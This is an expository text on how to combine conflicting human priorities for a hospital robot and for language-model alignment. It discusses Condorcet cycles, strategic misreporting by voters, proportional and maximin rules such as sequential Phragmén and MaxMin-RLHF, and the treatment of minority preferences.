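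Liu and colleagues present random output as a way to preserve minority preferences, but they prove that, without ties, the equilibrium is random only if there is no Condorcet winner. In one of their examples, a response beats three others with 53, 52 and 51% of the vote. The model would always give that response, even though the other three form a cycle. In a conflict between only D and Y, the lottery would likewise follow the 65 porters every time.

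A cycle can also make training unstable. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) studies methods that repeatedly collect comparisons of the current model's responses and retrain on them. The model may keep moving from one response to the next without settling. Keeping it closer to a fixed reference model makes training more stable.

For a hospital, the larger objection is that chance would lead to different treatment for patients in identical situations. The hospital could draw once a month and announce the result, which would make the robot predictable, but the same norm would then give way in every three-way case that month.

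### Voting on priorities or on verdicts

Even without a cycle, the porters might reject what their own majority order tells the robot to do. Take another hospital, where the majorities are consistent:

| Number of porters | Order |
|---|---|
| 40 | D, Y, Q |
| 30 | Y, D, Q |
| 30 | Q, D, Y |

Of the 100 porters, 70 rank D over Y, 70 rank D over Q, and 70 rank Y over Q. Kemeny, ranked pairs and Borda all give the order D, Y, Q. Now the robot must either arrive late, which breaks only D, or push past patients on a noisy route, which breaks both Y and Q. Under the merged order, it should be on time. But the 30 porters who put Y first and the 30 who put Q first would all rather it were late, so 60 of the 100 disagree with the merged order, even though majorities rank D above each of the other norms separately.

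The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied the general form of this problem in 2002. Suppose the robot may push past patients only if the delivery is urgent and the corridor is safe, and three managers judge a case:

| Manager | Urgent? | Safe? | Push past? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

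Each manager's judgments are consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons and rejects the conclusion. List and Pettit proved that no rule can treat all people alike, treat all questions alike and give consistent answers for every set of consistent judgments.

Condorcet cycles have the same structure. Ranking D, Y and Q means answering three yes-or-no questions: does D rank above Y, does Y rank above Q, and does Q rank above D? Of the eight possible combinations of answers, six give an order and two, all yes and all no, give a cycle. Each porter's answers give an order, but a majority answers yes to each question, which gives a cycle. *Aggregation of Votes with Multiple Positions on Each Issue* (2015) treats both problems as votes on several questions where only some combinations of answers are feasible, and examines which sets of feasible combinations allow a non-trivial rule that decides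 each question separately.

The alternative is to apply each porter's own order to the case and count the verdicts. Jérôme Lang, Jérôme Mengin and Lirong Xia have studied elections in which voters have lexicographic preferences over several issues. They show that, for many voting rules, finding the winner amounts to satisfying logical conditions with the greatest possible total weight, a standard problem for which good software exists. With only two or three actions, as in a corridor, a computer can work out each porter's choice directly from that porter's model.

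Counting verdicts is better if the hospital wants to do what most porters would accept in each case. But it must then keep a model of every porter, and it can't tell patients in advance which norm will give way. Voting on priorities produces a short rule that staff can inspect and criticise, but the rule will give some verdicts that most porters reject. Before adopting such a rule, the hospital could test it on past deliveries and look for cases where most porters' own priority orders would have led to a different verdict.

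## What happens to people whose priorities are in the minority?

A rule can be consistent and still go against the same people every time. Suppose 70 of the hospital's porters care only about minutes of delay, so they always follow D (deliver on time). The other 30 care only about how many patients have to step aside, so they always follow Y (yield to patients). Two norms can't form a cycle, so every voting rule puts D first. The outcome for the 30 depends on how the hospital turns that result into instructions for the robot.

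### How much does an average concede?

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* works this out for a system that averages people's weights, as the Moral Machine system does. It assumes two groups whose members all have the same weights. Let $u$ be the majority's weight vector and $v$ the minority's, both of length 1, and let $\alpha$ be the minority's share. The average is

$$c=(1-\alpha)\,u+\alpha\,v$$

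Only its direction matters, because doubling every weight changes no decision.

In each case there are two options, and a group's choice depends on which side of a dividing line the difference between them falls. The line is perpendicular to the group's weight vector. If the differences point in all directions equally often, two groups whose vectors are at an angle $\varphi$ disagree in $\varphi/180°$ of cases. The average lies between the two groups, so whenever it departs from the majority's choice it matches the minority's. The minority's share of the disputes is therefore

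$$\frac{\text{angle between } c \text{ and } u}{\text{angle between } v \text{ and } u}$$

For the porters, $u=(1,0)$ and $v=(0,1)$, which are 90° apart. The average is $(0.7,\,0.3)$, and its angle to the majority's vector is $\arctan(0.3/0.7)$, or 23.2°. The 30 porters thus win 23.2/90 of the disputes, or 26%. In the corridor, the robot therefore waits only if there are more than 2.3 patients for each minute of delay.

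The result is worse for groups that want opposite things. Suppose both groups want fewer road deaths but care almost four times as much about who dies, with one group favouring passengers and the other pedestrians. Their vectors are about 150° apart. If the minority is 30% of people, the average is only 18.8° from the majority's vector, so the minority wins 12.5% of disputes.

| Angle between the groups | Share of cases in dispute | Won by a 10% minority | Won by a 30% minority | Won by a 45% minority |
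|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 9.7% | 29.6% | 44.9% |
| 90° | 50% | 7.0% | 25.8% | 43.7% |
| 150° | 83% | 2.3% | 12.5% | 36.4% |

When groups nearly agree, they have few disputes, and each group wins a share of them almost in proportion to its size. As the groups disagree more, they have more disputes and the minority wins a smaller share of them.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

The paper describes its uniform groups as a simplification and says the problems wouldn't disappear if people within each group differed. The figures could change a lot, though.

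Equal vector lengths matter most. The vectors that Noothigattu and colleagues fitted to Moral Machine visitors could have any length. If the 30 porters answered more consistently than the majority of 70 and so had vectors twice as long, they would win 45% of the disputes. Disagreement within the majority also helps a united minority win more than its share, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel out.

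The 26% also depends on which cases come up. The robot doesn't wait when a delivery involves one patient per minute of delay, but it does when there are three. The same average therefore gives the 30 porters almost everything they want in a hospital where corridors are crowded and three is usual, and almost nothing where one is usual.

The 150° row can't apply to people who merely rank the same norms differently. If nobody counts a violation as a good thing, no weight is negative, and two weight vectors without negative entries are at most 90° apart. If the vectors are also equally long and the cases are evenly spread, a 30% minority would win between 26 and 30% of disputes, close to its share.

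### A strict order concedes nothing

If the hospital instead learns a strict order from the majority, D ranks above Y and the robot never waits, however many patients are in the way. The 30 porters then lose every dispute, whereas under averaged weights a large enough crowd would still have stopped the robot.

With more than two norms, a group that loses on one pair may win on another. Take the earlier hundred porters, of whom 40 hold the order D, Y, Q (keep quiet), 35 hold Y, Q, D and 25 hold Q, D, Y. If conflicts between each pair are equally common, the groups see their own choice followed this often:

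| Rule for the robot | The 40 | The 35 | The 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strict order: D, Y, Q | 100% | 33% | 33% |
| The majority's choice for each pair | 67% | 67% | 67% |

Following the majority on each pair of norms treats the three groups equally, but forcing the cycle of majorities into one order settles every decision the way the group of 40 prefers, even though that group is also a minority.

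### Misreporting priorities

Averaging also gives people a reason to misstate their weights. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* models this as a game in which each group may report any vector of length 1 and wants the average to be as close as possible to its true vector. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can move the average exactly where it wants. If the 30 porters are honest, the 70 can report weights of 0.90 for D and −0.43 for Y, as if they liked making patients step aside. The two groups' weights for Y then cancel out, and the robot considers only delay.

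The minority can shift the average too, but by at most $\arcsin\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$, which is 25.4° for a 30% minority. Its best lie is sometimes to understate how much it disagrees with the majority. If the groups are 150° apart and the majority is honest, the minority does best by claiming to be only 115° away, which raises its share of disputes from 12.5% to 17%.

A pure equilibrium is a pair of reports where neither group would gain by changing only its own. The paper proves that one exists only if the groups' true vectors are less than $180°-\arcsin\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$ apart, or 154.6° for a 30% minority, and that the majority then wins every dispute. If the groups are further apart, they keep changing their reports. To offset the minority's pull, the majority has to tilt its report past the point directly opposite the minority's true vector. The minority then gains by pulling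 the average the other way, so the majority has to tilt its report back.

The game assumes that people know how large the groups are and where the average lies. The paper argues informally that members of a group needn't coordinate, since each wants what the group wants. Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to misreport their priorities, because the idea of using their answers to make decisions came later. Porters voting on a robot they will work beside every day would have more reason to do so. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies the same incentive among people who compare a language model's responses. It calls a training method strategyproof if misreporting never helps them, and judges the trained model by the average welfare it achieves.

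### Medians and random deciders

To compare the alternatives, suppose the robot makes ten deliveries. On each one, it can either wait and arrive ten minutes late, or push through and make ten patients step aside.

| Method | Deliveries on which the robot waits, as the 30 porters want |
|---|---|
| Strict order from the majority | 0 |
| Average of everyone's weights | 0 |
| Median of each weight | 0 |
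| Randomly chosen decider | 3 on average |
| Proportional rule over the sequence | 3 |
| Best result for the worse-off group | 5 on average |

Taking the median of each weight separately prevents any one person from gaining by lying, though a group acting together sometimes can. But it doesn't help the minority. More than half of the porters have identical weights, so the median always matches those weights, even when everyone is honest.

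With a random decider, one porter is drawn by lot for each delivery, and the robot follows that porter's priorities. Nobody gains by lying, because a porter's report has an effect only if that porter is drawn. The minority wins 30% of disputes on average. Economists have long known of this method and called it unattractive because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* adds that it may be unsuitable for major decisions, and that people may trust their colleagues' preferences more than a random stranger's.

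The random decider also misses compromises. Suppose the hospital opens a back corridor where the blood arrives two minutes late and two patients have to step aside. No porter likes this route best, so the random decider never takes it. Instead, the blood is three minutes late and seven patients step aside on average, which is worse than the back corridor by both groups' standards. With averaged weights, the hospital would choose the back corridor, because its penalty is 2, compared with 3 for pushing through and 7 for waiting.

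*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a hospital that has only comparisons between pairs of norms may not even be able to imitate the lottery. North and South produce identical comparisons, since every one splits 50 to 50 in both hospitals. But the lottery would put D first half the time in North, where half the porters do, and never in South, where nobody does.

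Still, comparisons limit what share of people can put each norm first. Anyone who puts D first also prefers it to every other norm, so the share of such people can't exceed the lowest percentage D gets in any comparison. For the hundred porters, this gives at most 40% for D, 35% for Y and 25% for Q. These limits add up to 100%, so they must be the true shares. Kim and colleagues work out which shares are possible and choose each option with a probability close to its possible shares. They also limit what a group can gain by lying, so that no group smaller than the whole population can make its favourite certain. Their guarantee of proportionality covers only first choices, so it doesn't ensure that a group at least gets its second choice.

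### Taking turns

If the robot makes many decisions, the hospital can divide them among groups without a lottery. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, study rules under which a group of 30% of the voters that agrees in every round is entitled to 30% of the decisions. If the group agrees in only half of the rounds, it is entitled to 15%.

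In sequential Phragmén, one of these rules, every porter earns one imaginary coin a minute and each decision costs 100 coins. The first option whose supporters have 100 coins between them wins, and they spend those coins. The 70 can afford a decision after 1.43 minutes and another after 2.86, so they win the first two deliveries. The 30 have saved 100 coins after 3.33 minutes, before the 70 can afford a third decision at 4.29, so the robot waits on the third delivery. Over ten deliveries, the 70 win seven and the 30 win three. If a randomly chosen porter decided each delivery instead, the 30 would have about a 3% chance of winning none.

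This rule can be applied without knowing future decisions. It guarantees that some member of the group is satisfied often enough, but it may be a different member each time. Proportional approval voting gives the stronger guarantee that at least one member is personally satisfied that often. It does this by giving less weight to each further win for the same person, but it requires all the decisions to be known in advance. No proportional rule of this kind is strategyproof.

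Chandak and colleagues tried these rules on Moral Machine data. They fitted a separate preference model to the answers from each of 197 countries and used these models as voters. They also trained a single combined model on 100 answers from every country. In each of 100 rounds, every country's model approved one of 100 options. Approval voting, which takes the option with the most approvals, made the same choice as the combined model in 84% of rounds. The combined model therefore acted much like a plurality vote, despite learning equally from every country. The rules that aim for proportionality spread satisfaction more evenly and did better for the countries that were among the least satisfied.

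The researchers selected options on which the countries disagreed strongly, because randomly drawn options produced very similar preferences across countries. So the problem may arise between countries in only a small share of dilemmas. The test can't show what happens to minorities within a country, because each country's model had already combined their preferences with everyone else's.

In ballots from American elections, proportional approval voting made voters' satisfaction more equal than the usual count did, and lowered the average by an almost negligible amount. But proportional rules like this one treat every decision as equally important, so a porter who is outvoted on something he cares about deeply may get his way on a trivial decision in return.

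### Putting the worst-off group first

Another approach is to make the least satisfied group as well off as possible. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) does this for language models. It sorts people into groups by expectation-maximisation and fits a reward model to each group. At every training step, it finds the group that the current language model serves worst and adjusts the language model to serve that group better.

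The first experiment used a single reward model. GPT-4 simulated users from two groups with different preferences, and later judged how often each trained model's answers beat those of the model it started from.

| Training | Reward model's accuracy (majority, minority) | Win rate (majority, minority) |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, groups of equal size | 67%, 70% | 56%, 52% |
| One reward model, groups in a ratio of 10 to 1 | 72%, 42% | 55%, 45% |
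| Maximin training | – | 58%, 60% |

With a majority-to-minority ratio of 10 to 1, the reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss. Maximin training did better for both groups. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe fitting their group models to evenly mixed data, so the fair comparison is with the first row, where the gap is smaller. The judge's results also cover only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points could be chance. In a smaller experiment, the majority wanted film reviews to be positive and the minority wanted them short. A single review can satisfy both groups, which isn't possible when norms conflict.

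When somebody has to lose, maximin ignores the size of the groups. On the ten deliveries, it would wait half the time for a single porter, just as it would for 30, provided the hospital recognised him as a group. It also needs the groups' scores to be on a common scale, since a group whose reward model happens to give low scores will look badly served. *MPO* (2025) mentions notable practical limitations of the maximin method and proposes mixing preferences after training instead.

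### Keeping the disagreement

All these methods produce one policy. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, instead train a small set of reward models that together reproduce the disagreement. If $p$ is the share of people who prefer one response to another, and $\hat p$ is the weighted share of reward models that do, the set is calibrated to within $\varepsilon$ when

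$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat p-p)^2\right]\le\varepsilon$$

Three models with weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 would match the hundred porters exactly, including their cycle. In general, the number of models needed grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, however many people there are. On four datasets of language-model responses, sets of two to four models matched people's disagreement better than any single model that always picks one response could. The improvement levelled off at about six models.

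The method doesn't need a record of who gave which answer, but this also means it can't recover the real groups. Models calibrated to comparisons from North might have South's priority orders.

Calibration also doesn't determine how to use the models. A chatbot can present several views or let the user choose one, but a robot in a corridor has to act. If it picks a model at random each time, it becomes a random decider. Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer for highly contested questions, but the robot has no neutral option, because stopping in the corridor delays the blood.

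### Can comparisons show how much people care?

A minority might deserve to win because it has more at stake. *Distortion of AI Alignment* studies how much average welfare a method can lose when it learns only from comparisons, assuming that people choose by the Boltzmann formula.

Suppose 20 of 100 patients use wheelchairs. Option A gives each of them a benefit of 1 and gives the other 80 nothing. Option B gives each of the 80 a benefit of 0.1 and the wheelchair users nothing. At $\beta=5$, the wheelchair users choose A 99% of the time, while the others choose it 38% of the time. Each option wins half of all comparisons, but the average benefit is 0.20 for A and 0.08 for B. If there are many options like B and each person makes only one comparison, no voting rule can identify A better than guessing would.

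The paper proves that in the worst case every such rule loses a factor of at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

or about 2.5 at $\beta=5$. Maximal lotteries, which the previous section used for cycles, never do worse than this. The usual method of fitting one reward model can. Its loss can even grow exponentially with $\beta$ when the trained model has to stay close to the model it started from.

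These bounds protect a minority only if its stakes are high enough to raise the average. The 30 porters care no more than the 70, so the option with the highest average welfare may go against them every time. The paper therefore treats high average welfare as necessary but not sufficient.

### When should the majority simply win?

Some minority answers are mistakes. If all 100 porters put D first but slip 10% of the time, a proportional rule would reproduce the slips, and the robot would get one delivery in ten wrong. A majority rule would get every delivery right. The hospital should therefore ask the same people again before reserving a share of decisions for a minority, as Boerstler and colleagues did in the kidney study.

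Other minority priorities are sincere but objectionable. If one porter would yield only to patients of his own ethnic group, a random decider would act on that once in a hundred deliveries. The hospital can rule out such priorities in advance, but it should give its reasons, because unpopularity is a poor test. Halpern and colleagues show that removing reward models that disagree with the population unusually often worsens calibration by only a limited amount. Suppose the hospital removes any model whose rate of disagreement is more than five times the lowest possible rate. If the hospital is split 90 to 10, a model of the minority disagrees with nine times as many people as a model of the majority, so it would be removed whatever the minority's view was. If the split is 70 to 30, the ratio is about 2.3, so the model would be kept even if the view were objectionable.

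Proportional conduct can also be unpredictable. Under sequential Phragmén, the robot pushes through twice and then waits, so a patient who meets it in the corridor can't know whether to step aside. Like a maximal lottery, the rule also treats patients in identical situations differently. For some norms, sharing out the decisions would defeat the purpose. For example, if 30% of people prefer to drive on the left, having cars do so 30% of the time would help nobody.

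The hospital could keep the robot predictable by dividing kinds of conflict, rather than individual deliveries, between the two groups. If the same majority of 70 porters and minority of 30 disagreed about ten kinds of conflict, the majority would settle seven and the minority three, and the robot would act the same way in every conflict of a given kind. The minority could choose the three that matter most to it.

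But the result may no longer be a priority order. Suppose the 70 have the order D, Y, Q and the 30 have Q, Y, D, and the hospital uses sequential Phragmén to settle the three pairs one after another. The majority wins the first two pairs and the minority wins the third. If D against Q comes last, the robot must put D above Y, Y above Q and Q above D, which is a cycle that neither group holds. If D against Y comes last, the result is the consistent order Y, D, Q. Whoever chooses the sequence of the pairs therefore decides both what the minority gets and whether the robot ends up with a priority order.
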